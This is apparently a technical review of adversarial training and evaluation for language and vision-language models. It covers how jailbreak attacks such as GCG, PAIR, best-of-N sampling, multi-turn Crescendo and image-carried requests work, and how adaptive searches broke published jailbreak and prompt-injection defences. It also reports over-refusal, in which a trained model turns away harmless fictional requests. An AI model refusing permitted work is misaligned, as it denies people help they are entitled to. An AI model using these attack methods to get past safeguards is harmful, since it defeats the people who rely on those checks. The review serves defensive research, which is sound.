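This control removed the attacker altogether, so it cannot show whether the attacker's harmful goal mattered. Xhonneux and colleagues mention an alternative, an attacker that makes the safe answer less likely, but leave it for future work. On Phi-3, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time after CAT and never after CAPO, although both methods used a targeted attacker on embeddings. The methods differed in their losses, perturbation limits and length of training. The effect of any of these differences could be as large as the effect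 of the attacker's goal on Llama-3.

Across several versions of Gemma, the loss under the embedding attack correlated closely with the loss under GCG (r = 0.99). The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from only about four models. Both losses also measure the probability of a harmful answer, so the correlation is not evidence about attackers with different goals.

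Adding attackers in deeper layers reduced attack success further. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, PAIR succeeded 17.7% of the time after embedding-space training alone, according to the HarmBench judge, and 5.0% of the time when the training also included targeted attackers in four hidden layers. GCG's success rate fell from 8.0% to 1.8%.

Later embedding-space methods have mostly kept the harmful target. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with rewritten prompts during training, and defines both attacks as searches for inputs that make a harmful answer more likely. This makes sense for a defender who wants the best protection, but it adds little evidence about whether the training attacker's goal matters.

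### A 2026 argument against fixed targets

A jailbroken model may comply directly, play a role, hide its answer in computer code or switch languages. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a training attacker with a fixed harmful target exposes the model to only a narrow part of this range. Their attacker has no target text and looks for many different ways to change the model's behaviour at once.

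The attacker chooses K directions, v₁ to v_K, each of length 1. It adds one of them, multiplied by a strength λ, to the activations of every token at layer 10 and records how the activations at layer 20 change. Let cₖ be the average change that direction vₖ causes across a batch of harmful requests. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K}\ \big\|\,[\,c_1,\dots,c_K\,]\,\big\|_{*}$$

The nuclear norm ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how far the matrix extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. It is larger when the changes are large and point in different directions. Two columns of length 1 have a nuclear norm of √2, or about 1.41, if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. Changes that point in different directions for different requests cancel out in the average over requests, so the norm is also larger when each change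 is consistent across requests.

In the main experiments, Chen's team used 64 directions, batches of eight requests and ten optimisation steps. They then trained the model to refuse the harmful requests under these perturbations and to answer ordinary requests as the original model would.

They tested three open models with seven attacks, and the table shows StrongReject scores averaged over those attacks. The scores measure how harmful and useful an answer is, so they are not attack success rates, and a lower score means less harmful help. ReFAT, an earlier method from another group, removes a single direction associated with refusal and also uses no target text.

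| Model | Original | Targeted latent training | ReFAT | Target-free training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 5.3 |

The target-free version had the lowest average score on every model. On Llama-3, about two-thirds of its advantage over targeted training came from CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as coding tasks. Target-free training scored 8.3 on that attack, compared with 19.2 for targeted training. Over the other six attacks, target-free training averaged 3.5 and targeted training 4.5. The improvement was broader on Qwen and Mistral, where CodeChameleon accounted for only about 30% of it.

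Target-free training also caused fewer needless refusals on Llama-3, which refused 19.5% of harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones, compared with 38.4% after targeted training. On Mistral the rates were nearly equal, at 4.2% and 4.7%.

These results seem to contradict Sheshadri's, in which removing the harmful target made protection worse. ReFAT helps to reconcile them. It also has no target text, but it explores one direction at a time, and it scored close to targeted training on all three models. So removing the target doesn't seem to explain the gain on its own, and the variety of the perturbations is a more plausible cause.

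Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of that variety in another experiment on Qwen. Training with one targeted direction protected the model better than refusal training without perturbations, and training with 64 very different target-free directions protected it better still. Using 512 directions gave no further improvement. They interpret these results as causal evidence that robustness comes from covering different behaviours.

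The experiment supports a weaker conclusion because the attacker's objective and the number of directions both changed between the second and third conditions. It did not test one target-free direction, 64 target-free directions that closely resemble each other, or 64 targeted directions that each aim at a different harmful answer. If training with those 64 targeted directions worked as well as target-free training, the problem would be too few targets rather than targeting itself.

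### Is the target-free attacker generic?

Chen's attacker uses no harmful answers, and its objective could apply to any set of requests. By that standard, it is more generic than the untargeted attacker in Sheshadri's experiment, whose objective depended on what a refusal looked like.

But it runs only on harmful requests, which reintroduces the harmful goal. A safety-trained model normally refuses such requests, so a large and consistent change in its behaviour often means that it stops refusing. In one recorded search, 17% of the outputs counted as harmful with random directions. After two optimisation steps the figure was 72%, and it stayed between 62% and 72% for the rest of the search. The harmful outputs also became more varied in meaning.

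Nothing in the nuclear norm favours harm, so the same search run on requests for recipes would probably produce strange recipes. The defender also supplies refusals as the correct answers during training. For Qwen, Chen's team used a strength of λ = 15, which gave the lowest jailbreak scores of the several values they compared.

The search therefore shows that a defender who has a list of requests the model should refuse can find varied harmful behaviour without writing examples of it. In FARE, by contrast, neither the pictures nor the loss had any connection with harm.

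### Where the harmful goal enters training

A harmful goal can be part of the requests, the attacker's objective, or the answers that the weight update makes more or less likely. The studies differ in all three.

| Training | Requests | Attacker's objective | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, Llama-2 | From examples labelled desirable | Make the desired answer unlikely | Favour the desired answer |
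| Sheshadri and colleagues, untargeted | Harmful | Make the refusal unlikely | Favour refusal over a harmful answer |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, targeted | Harmful | Make a harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely | Favour refusal over a harmful answer |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Harmful | Make a harmful answer likely | Favour refusal over a harmful answer |
| Chen and colleagues | Harmful | Change later activations strongly and in varied ways | Favour refusal |

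Only Sheshadri's two versions come close to changing only the attacker's objective. They support the claim that the goal matters for prefilling and GCG, but they were tested on one model from 2024 with one judge. Chen's comparison is newer and covers three models, but it also changes where the perturbation acts, the number of directions and whether different requests share them. It also omits prefilling, the attack for which an untargeted goal hurt robustness most.

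None of these experiments trains a language model on ordinary requests with a generic loss and then measures jailbreaks, the closest equivalent to putting a FARE encoder into LLaVA. A direct test would train four copies of the same model, one for each combination of request type (ordinary or harmful) and attacker (untargeted or aiming for a chosen wrong answer). The perturbed layers, the limit ε and the number of training steps would stay the same. For ordinary requests, the chosen answer would be wrong but harmless. If training on ordinary requests gave little protection with either attacker, the benefit in the existing studies would come mainly from training the model to refuse while under attack. If it gave substantial protection, that would provide evidence, currently missing for language models, that generic robustness helps against jailbreaks.

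## What happens when the attacker makes a different kind of change?

The contrast between GCG and PAIR on Phi-3 suggests that protection depends on the kind of change an attacker makes, even when the goal stays the same. A real attacker has no reason to stay within the perturbation set used in training.

An attacker can leave the set by making a larger change of the same kind, such as adding more tokens, or a different kind of change, such as inserting unrelated text, rewording the request, spreading it over a conversation or conveying it in a picture. With images, protection weakened at larger pixel budgets, and training on one type of pixel change sometimes lowered accuracy under another.

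### Longer suffixes

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, tested what happens when only the size of the change grows. They trained five open language models against GCG, an attack that appends a string of tokens called a suffix, and fixed the suffix length at between 5 and 50 tokens. They then attacked the models with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes cut attack success by at least 30% in every setting, even when the attacker's suffix was six times as long.

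Success under GCG tended to rise with the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where the two M's are the suffix lengths in the attack and in training. The correlation was above 0.7 on all five models. The square root favours the defender. Doubling the training length halves the ratio, and the attacker then needs a suffix four times as long to restore it.

The ratio comes from a proof about a simplified one-layer transformer that learns to predict numbers from examples in its prompt. The proof covers an untargeted attack, in which the attacker only tries to increase the prediction error, so the evidence about jailbreaks comes from the experiments.

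Fu's team also ran two attacks that add no suffix. PAIR rewords the request, and DeepInception places it inside nested fictional scenes. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for several training lengths.

| Attack and model | No training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76 | 39 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
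| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84 | 53 | 48 | 42 | 55 |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 20 | 17 | 25 | 26 |

Training on suffixes stopped DeepInception completely. It also reduced PAIR's success, but most of the reduction came from the shortest suffixes, and longer ones added little or nothing. Some of the benefit may come from extra refusal training in general, because the comparison is with the original models, not with models given refusal training alone. A defender who measured only suffix attacks could keep lengthening the training suffixes with little or no gain against PAIR.

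### Word swaps and inserted text

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score text, which avoids the need to judge harm. Retrievers search a large collection for passages relevant to a query, rerankers put the retrieved passages in a better order, and reward models rate chatbot answers so that developers can train on the ratings. In every case, the attacker wants a text to get a higher score than it deserves.

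Three of the attacks edit words in the text. "Rudimentary" edits introduce typing errors or delete, duplicate and swap words. HotFlip, a relative of GCG, uses gradients to choose token swaps, and the third attack uses a language model to suggest plausible replacements. These three attacks succeed if an irrelevant passage reaches first place or a rejected answer outscores the preferred one. Two other attacks insert text, either an unrelated sentence or, for search models, the query itself. Inserting a sentence succeeds if it raises the score of a good text by any amount.

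For rudimentary edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences, the team trained the models with a penalty on any increase in score:

$$L=L_{\text{base}}+w\,\max\big(0,\ s(x')-s(x)\big)^2$$

Here s is the score, x the original text, x′ the altered text and w the strength of the training. A similar penalty stops an irrelevant passage with the query inserted from outscoring a relevant one. The team also trained models with paraphrases, which should receive the same score as the original, and with a single step of projected gradient descent on the token embeddings, where the budget ε sets the strength.

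To test transfer, they trained each model at low, medium and high strength and treated the untrained version as strength zero. They then computed Spearman's ρ, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises. For word edits, they correlated training strength with the number of edits an attack needed, so a positive ρ means that more strongly trained models tended to be harder to attack. For inserted text, they used the attack success rate instead, so a negative ρ means the same thing. The table gives ρ for inserted sentences.

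| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary edits | −0.28 | 0.32 | −0.17 |
| HotFlip swaps | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| Embedding perturbations | −0.58 | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| Paraphrases | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Inserted text | −0.96 | −0.76 | −0.42 |

Only training on inserted text helped consistently. With rerankers, insertions succeeded more often as training on rudimentary edits got stronger, and at medium strength the success rate rose from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on inserted text cut the rate to 0.2%.

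A large ρ can accompany a small effect, because ρ measures the consistency of an effect, not its size. For retrievers trained on embedding perturbations, ρ was −0.58, but at medium strength the attack success rate fell only from 31.2% to 28.2%. Training on inserted text lowered it to 10.2%.

Transfer in the other direction depended on the model's task. Training on inserted text raised the average number of edits HotFlip needed against the reward model from 94 to 142, a bigger improvement than embedding perturbations produced. On the reranker, the same training lowered the average from 62 edits to 52.

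Conflicting aims don't easily explain these failures, because neither a swapped word nor an inserted sentence should raise the score. The models had learned this rule for one kind of change but often failed to apply it to the other. The insertion tests used randomly chosen sentences, so an attacker who searched for the best sentence would probably succeed more often.

Combining the methods gave the broadest protection. Sentence insertions succeeded against the combined reranker 0.32% of the time, and HotFlip attacks needed an average of 151 edits. Tamber's team also tested their combined reward model by training chatbots with it. A chatbot trained to earn high scores can learn to write whatever the reward model overrates, and it isn't limited to a fixed list of changes. A language-model judge preferred chatbots trained with the combined reward model in about 46% of comparisons and those trained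 with the ordinary one in 39% to 43%, with the rest ties. The gain is small but statistically significant, and the reward model's combined training had not included this kind of attack.

### Attacks discovered by reinforcement learning

Instead of choosing a list of changes by hand, a defender can train an attacker to find them. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, used reinforcement learning to train one language model to rewrite harmful requests so that another, Llama-3.1-8B, would answer them. They gave the attacker no examples of jailbreaks. Its reward was

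$$R=S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}}$$

The first factor is zero if the target refuses, and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing the answer is. The second factor measures how well the answer fulfils the original request. Because the two are multiplied, an attacker who makes a request harmless just to get an answer scores low.

They then trained Llama to refuse the successful rewrites. The training data also included direct harmful requests to refuse and ordinary requests to answer. They tested the model on five kinds of attack not used in training. TAP searches a branching tree of rewrites, AutoDAN repeatedly mutates prompts, PAP uses persuasion techniques, and the translation attack translates the request into a language with little training data. The table shows StrongReject scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over two sets of 100 requests.

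| Attack | Original model | CHASE-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The average score fell by 43.2%. When the team repeated the training with rewrites from PAIR instead of their own learned attacker, the average fell by 28.6%. That version did well against PAIR but worse against AutoDAN, TAP and PAP. The choice of training attacks therefore matters, although the team tested only one alternative. Much of the benefit did not depend on the learned attacker, since training with PAIR still achieved two-thirds of the average reduction. After three rounds of training both the attacker and the defender, the average reduction reached 76.0%.

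Four of the five test attacks reword a request in ordinary language, although Markasserithodi and colleagues describe the attacks as mechanistically distinct. These four differ mainly in how they search for the wording, and the reworded requests can look much alike. Translation is a more distinct kind of change, and the training brought no clear benefit against it. On one set of requests, the translation score rose from 0.040 to 0.115, though both values are low.

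The model's wrong refusals also suggest that it learned to recognise a style. It wrongly refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a benchmark of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. It answered 76% of the requests for definitions but only 8% of the harmless requests set in games or fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50. The team acknowledge that the model classifies requests by framing rather than by the user's intent. Jailbreaks are often disguised as fiction, so refusing fictional requests protects against many attacks, but it also turns away people who want help with a story.

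### Requests carried by pictures or conversations

An attacker can use a picture to convey a harmful request without optimising pixel changes. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compares image and text versions of several attacks on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the image versions, the picture's meaning supplies the harmful part of the request. The attacker faced no limit on pixel changes and, in most tests, had five tries at each request.

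The largest gap between the image and text versions appeared when the request was written in symbols. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40.9% of the requests in the image version and 10.7% in the text version. Azulay's team conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to images. The gap was much smaller on other models. GPT-5.2 complied with 8.2% of requests in the image version and 5.7% in the text version, while Gemini 3.1 Pro complied slightly more often with the text version.

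Riddles worked better as text than as pictures on all five models with results for both. On Claude Haiku 4.5, text riddles succeeded 39.6% of the time and picture riddles 13.8%. Models misunderstood the picture riddles more often, so some of those attacks failed because of weak visual reasoning and may succeed as models improve. As with HADES, there is little reason to expect an encoder that resists pixel perturbations to stop either attack.

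A defence can also check the model's answers instead of its input. Azulay and colleagues found that a small classifier that did this flagged most of the harmful answers produced by the symbol attack. It still had to recognise harm in an answer, but not the kind of change the attacker had made.

An attacker can also move outside the training set by holding a conversation instead of sending a single message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) had experienced human testers attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B through a chat window. Against the version with latent adversarial training, the testers succeeded on 75.4% of 240 harmful tasks, while six automated single-message attacks together succeeded on 10.0%. The corresponding rates were 51.7% and 8.3% for a second defence, and 87.9% and 68.3% for a third. The testers also succeeded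 on 70.4% of tasks against the fourth, a closed model called Cygnet, which had no comparable automated test.

These figures do not isolate the effect of a longer conversation. Up to three people could attempt each task, each for up to 30 minutes, and they could use approaches that the automated attacks would never produce. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the human and automated attacks. Still, single-message tests had made the defences look far safer than they were against a person who could hold a conversation with the model.

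Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues later offered a partial explanation in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025). They studied Crescendo, a jailbreak in which the attacker works towards a harmful goal over several messages. In safety-trained models, the internal activations for the resulting answers often looked more like those for benign text than for harmful text, especially as the conversation grew longer. A defence that relies on detecting harmful activations can therefore miss these answers.

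In tests for *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreak conversations, attacks spread over several messages still exposed more weaknesses than single-message attacks. Developers now also train models on such conversations. According to *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), these defences improve overall robustness but may miss risk that builds up early in a conversation, or respond so broadly that the model becomes less helpful.

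### Does a shared desired behaviour explain transfer?

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that transfer depends more on whether two attacks call for the same correction than on how similar they look. The paper studies consistency training, which teaches a model to treat an altered prompt as it would the clean one. One version, BCT, trains the model to give its clean-prompt answer to the altered prompt. Another, MLPCT, trains it to match some of its internal activations across the two prompts.

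They trained three copies of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, each against a different threat. They then tested every copy on four measures, all of which are better when lower:

- The sycophancy measure starts from how much more often the model picks an answer when the prompt nudges it toward that answer. It divides this increase after training by the increase before training, so the original model scores 1.00.
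- The jailbreak measure is the share of harmful requests from a dataset called ClearHarm that the model answers.
- The frustration measure is a judge's rating, from 0 to 10, of how distressed the model's replies sound, averaged over 20 turns in which the user rejects every answer.
- The prefilling measure is the increase in the rate of compliance under a prefilling attack.

| Training threat and method | Sycophancy | Jailbreak | Frustration | Prefilling |
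|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, MLPCT | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreak, BCT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration, BCT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training on jailbreaks cut sycophancy from 1.00 to 0.42, and training on sycophancy cut prefilling from 0.52 to 0.34. Gautam's team suggest that in these cases a confident but misleading context pushes the model the wrong way, and the model learns to resist it. In two other cases, training against one problem seems to have made another worse. Sycophancy training raised frustration from 4.50 to 5.91, and frustration training raised the jailbreak measure from 0.49 to 0.87. They propose that frustration training taught the model to stay calm and keep engaging, which helps with an impatient user but is dangerous when the model should refuse.

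But that failure may not have happened. Elsewhere, the paper reports the same two numbers as refusal rates on ClearHarm, which would mean that frustration training made the model refuse more harmful requests. The prefilling result supports this second reading. If the model already complied with 87% of harmful requests, prefilling could raise compliance by at most 13 percentage points, but the reported increase is 40. This check isn't conclusive, because the two tests used different judges and the original model's figures also add up to slightly more than 100%.

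The training method could also explain the rise in frustration. When the team trained with MLPCT on frustration itself, the score rose to 5.87, almost exactly as high as after sycophancy training. Two other methods that match internal activations or attention patterns also made frustration worse. The threat and the method changed together in the table, so this cell is weak evidence about whether sycophancy and frustration call for conflicting behaviour.

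The successful cells are also less clear than they look. Jailbreak training did not reduce jailbreaks, so the lower sycophancy score can't be jailbreak resistance carrying over. Compliance actually rose from 29% to 37% on unseen prompts from the same source as the training data. The sycophancy column may also mix ratios with raw rates, since the before-and-after figures given elsewhere for the MLPCT copy imply a ratio of about 0.15, not 0.04.

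Fine-tuning itself may account for some of the improvement. Prefilling attacks succeeded less often after all three kinds of training, including training on frustration. In a separate control, the team trained Gemma on ordinary instructions with no consistency objective. Its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 3.20, and its refusal rate on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 65%. The cross-threat table has no such control, so we can't tell from it whether the improvement comes from a shared correction or a general effect of more training.

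In another experiment, they kept the desired behaviour fixed and changed only the position of the added text. They gave Gemma biographical facts about notorious figures such as Hitler, and questions that tested whether it had adopted the figure's values. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer answers. When the facts came before the question, BCT training on frustration raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5. When they came after the question, the same training lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0. The model should keep its own values in both cases, so a shared desired behaviour was not enough for transfer.

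The text scoring results support the same conclusion, since swaps and insertions called for the same response and transfer still often failed. Similarity between changes explains more of the evidence if similar changes are those that share the cues a model learns to react to. Attacks found by quite different searches can share a cue, such as a fictional setting, while moving a block of text can remove a cue. Whether the learned reaction is right then depends on the desired behaviour. CHASE's model reacted to fiction by refusing, which was correct for disguised harmful requests but wrong for ordinary stories.

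Transfer was strongest when both the cue and the desired behaviour stayed the same. In a related test with 32 biographical facts, a Gemma model without BCT training took on the identity of harmful figures 93% of the time. BCT training on facts about Hitler reduced this to zero for all 44 figures tested. Training on facts about Gandhi, which contained nothing harmful, worked just as well. However, the facts had the same format in training and testing, and the pool of training questions included the four test questions. The result therefore shows transfer from harmless to harmful content only within one narrow kind of change.

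## Does the measured robustness survive a stronger search?

A low attack success rate can mean that few harmful outputs are within reach, or that the attack failed to find them. Let v be the share of cases in which some permitted input would give the attacker what they want, and let g be the share in which such an input exists but the search misses it. A test measures v − g. When researchers compare an undefended model (subscript 0) with a defended one (subscript 1), the apparent benefit is

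$$(v_0-g_0)-(v_1-g_1)=(v_0-v_1)+(g_1-g_0)$$

The first bracket on the right is real protection. The second is how much more the defence hinders one particular search, and it can disappear with a better search. A search can miss harmful outputs because it stops too early, follows misleading gradients or optimises something other than harm.

### Searches that stop too early

The exact-sentence attack on LLaVA shows how much the number of steps can matter. With ordinary CLIP and a budget of 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues succeeded in 59.3% of attempts after 500 steps and in all of them after 10,000. A tester who stopped at 500 would have concluded that an undefended model resists about two in five attacks. Success at 500 steps also depended on the sentence. An insult to the user worked on all 25 photographs, but a command to send an email worked on only 7.

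At 4/255, every attempt succeeded with 500 steps. Search effort therefore mattered most at tighter budgets, where successful perturbations were harder to find, as they also are against a robust encoder. The team compared step counts only on ordinary CLIP, so more than 10,000 steps might still break FARE or TeCoA at 4/255.

In their captioning experiments, they attacked OpenFlamingo, another open image-and-text model, with an older method and a new one. The new attack tried several reference captions, dropped photographs whose captions it had already spoiled, and used its most precise computation only on the rest. At 4/255, the older attack left a captioning score of 2.9 with ordinary CLIP and 55.6 with FARE, while the new attack left 1.1 and 21.7. FARE's apparent advantage fell from 52.7 points to 20.6, almost entirely because the older attack was too weak for the robust encoder.

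Malik and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaVA at 8/255. Moving from a single-label attack to a similar combination of attacks cut the average captioning score from 39.0 to 13.0 with FARE, and from 64.1 to 41.6 with AdvXLCLIP-L. AdvXLCLIP-L still scored higher, but it lost about one-third of its score, and FARE lost two-thirds. On VQAv2, a visual question-answering test, ordinary CLIP kept 26.3% accuracy under the single-label attack and none under the combination. They also retested an earlier proposal to protect ordinary models by rewording the prompt, which had looked useful against the single-label attack. It brought only marginal gains against the combination.

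### Misleading gradients and added noise

If a defence flattens the loss around the original input, a gradient-based search has no direction to follow, even when a damaging input is close by. This happened with the MNIST classifier whose first layer filtered out small changes.

Text causes a similar problem even without a defence. An attacker can compute how a tiny change to a token's vector would affect the output, but must then replace the whole token, which is a much larger change. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommends searching over text directly. A model that withstands GCG has therefore given weaker evidence of robustness than an image model that withstands projected gradient descent. For example, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko,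 Croce and Flammarion, 2025) tested R2D2, a language model trained against GCG, and obtained harmful answers to all 50 requests with a random search that used no gradients. An earlier attack on R2D2 had succeeded 61% of the time on a different set of requests.

Defenders can also make gradients unreliable by adding random noise to each picture before the model sees it. The attacker then gets a different gradient every time. The standard response is to average over m draws of the noise, r₁ to r_m:

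$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta+r_j,\,y)$$

The random error in this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so 100 draws leave about a tenth of the error of one.

Malik's team tested noise as a defence for LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder. Even when the attacker averaged over a range of noise that included the defender's, the defence raised captioning and question-answering scores from near zero to levels comparable with robust encoders. Performance on clean pictures barely changed. The team suggests that optimised perturbations push a picture's features into a fragile region, and that noise moves them part of the way back. As the team added more noise, the average cosine similarity between the features of clean and attacked pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

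The benefit did not extend to fully adaptive attackers with complete access to the model and the defence. The team therefore recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers who do not know how the picture is processed at test time. Averaging was evidently not an attacker's best response, so a tester who tried only averaging would have reported robustness that a better-informed attacker could remove.

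The guarantees from randomised smoothing do hold against every attacker, but only for much smaller changes.

### A stand-in for harm

Many attacks on language models maximise the probability that the answer opens with an agreeable phrase, as a substitute for maximising harm. This probability is easy to compute, and an agreeable opening often leads to compliance. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search worked this way, and its success shows that the substitute can be good enough to find effective attacks.

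The search's failure is much weaker evidence than its success. Suppose that, on a defended model, one prompt produces an agreeable opening 90% of the time, but the model then refuses to continue in 99% of those answers. Another prompt produces that opening only 5% of the time, but gets a harmful answer with some other opening 30% of the time. The search prefers the first prompt, so the tester reports a success rate below 1%.

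An attacker can instead optimise judged harm directly. Let h(y) be a judge's score for answer y, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The attacker looks for an altered prompt x′ that maximises the average score over the answers the model might give:

$$J(x')=\sum_y P(y\mid x')\,h(y)$$

If the judge gives only 0 or 1, J is the probability that the answer falls in the harmful class H. The sum runs over far too many answers to compute, but the attacker can estimate its gradient by sampling:

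$$\nabla J(x')=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x')}\big[h(y)\,\nabla\log P(y\mid x')\big]$$

The attacker samples answers, scores them, and changes the prompt to make the high-scoring ones more likely. This estimator is usually called REINFORCE, and *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to propose an attack objective that is "adaptive, distributional, and semantic". The objective is adaptive because the harmful answers it targets come from the model under attack, distributional because it covers a distribution of answers, and semantic because a judge scores their meaning instead of their opening words.

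Sampling can also fail, because a batch with no harmful answers gives the search no direction. If the model gives a harmful answer one time in 1,000, about 90% of batches of 100 answers will contain none. Optimizing for an agreeable opening gives a signal much earlier, so an attacker might start with that and switch to judged harm later.

The judge's score is also only a proxy for harm, and an attacker who optimises it may find answers that fool the judge. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges are vulnerable to this, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. The choice of judge can change which model looks safest. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested five families of attack on seven models and found that the ranking depended on how the researchers measured success.

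The exact-sentence image attack directly optimises the output that counts as success. VisualAdv optimises only a proxy for harmful answers, so a low count of harmful answers under VisualAdv is weaker evidence of robustness than a low success count under the exact-sentence attack.

### How selection turns random changes into an attack

An attacker can do without gradients and stand-ins by altering a request at random, checking each answer and keeping whichever variant works. If each variant succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

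$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each random variant has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 independent variants has about a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who tries 3,000 has about a 95% chance. The attacker makes the changes at random and pursues the harmful goal only by discarding the failures. A test of average robustness on the same variants would measure a success rate of 0.1%.

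In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried up to 10,000 random variants of each request and got harmful answers to at least half the requests from every text model they tested.

Measured success rates grow more slowly than the formula predicts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 tries. If every request had the same chance p of succeeding on each try, p would be about 0.5%, and the attack would succeed on more than 99% of requests within 1,000 tries. The measured rate was 78% within 10,000 tries.

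*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the slowdown to differences between requests. For any one request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, but the chance of success per try, p, varies widely between requests and is extremely small for some. If 10% of requests have p = 0.01 and the rest have p = 0, the average is still 0.001, but 1,000 tries succeed on only about 10% of requests, rather than the 63% expected if every request had p = 0.001.

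In this example, the tries are not independent for an attacker who doesn't know which kind of request they have, because each failure makes later success less likely. After 500 failures, the chance that the request is one of the vulnerable ones has dropped from 10% to less than 0.1%. Variants can also fail together because they are all requests to the same model for the same thing, and a filter that recognises the topic may block every one.

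Averaged over requests, the attack success rate (ASR) roughly follows a power law:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR})\approx aN^{-b}$$

The constants a and b depend on the model. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. A tester with a small budget can therefore estimate the success rate of an attacker with ten times as many tries, which can't be done from a single success rate.

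Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a set of 1,000 harmless answers has about a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand for this reason.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used several kinds of search to attack 12 published defences. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of the 12. Their paper has since appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference.

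They searched for attacks using gradient descent, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested changes to promising prompts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most likely to work. They assumed the attacker had a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all.

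Some of the defences address jailbreaks. Others address prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that someone else's AI system will read. The table covers four defences that developers had trained or tuned on existing attacks. Three retrain the model, and the fourth, RPO, optimises a protective prompt.

| Defence | Attacker's goal | Search | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
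| Circuit Breakers | Harmful text | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| RPO | Harmful text | Reinforcement learning | 98 |
| RPO | Harmful text | Gradient descent | 96 |
| StruQ | A fixed phrase instead of the right answer | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | A harmful action by an AI agent | Evolutionary search | 96 |

The benchmarks differ, so the defences can't be ranked by these rates. MetaSecAlign gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. A fixed list of attacks had succeeded 2% of the time on the same agent tasks.

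Knowledge of the defence also helped the attacker. MELON looks for prompt injection by running an AI agent a second time with a harmless request and checking whether it takes the same actions. The evolutionary search beat MELON 76% of the time when given no information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when given full details. On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every one.

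Nasr's team compare these failures with early adversarial training on images, where training on precomputed perturbations did not stop attackers who searched for new ones. They argue that only training that searches for new attacks as it runs has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Latent and embedding-space training do search this way, so MetaSecAlign's failure does not show that they would fail too. The R2D2 case suggests, however, that an attacker can still succeed with attacks outside the space searched during training. Nasr's team also broke Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector trained against an optimising attacker.

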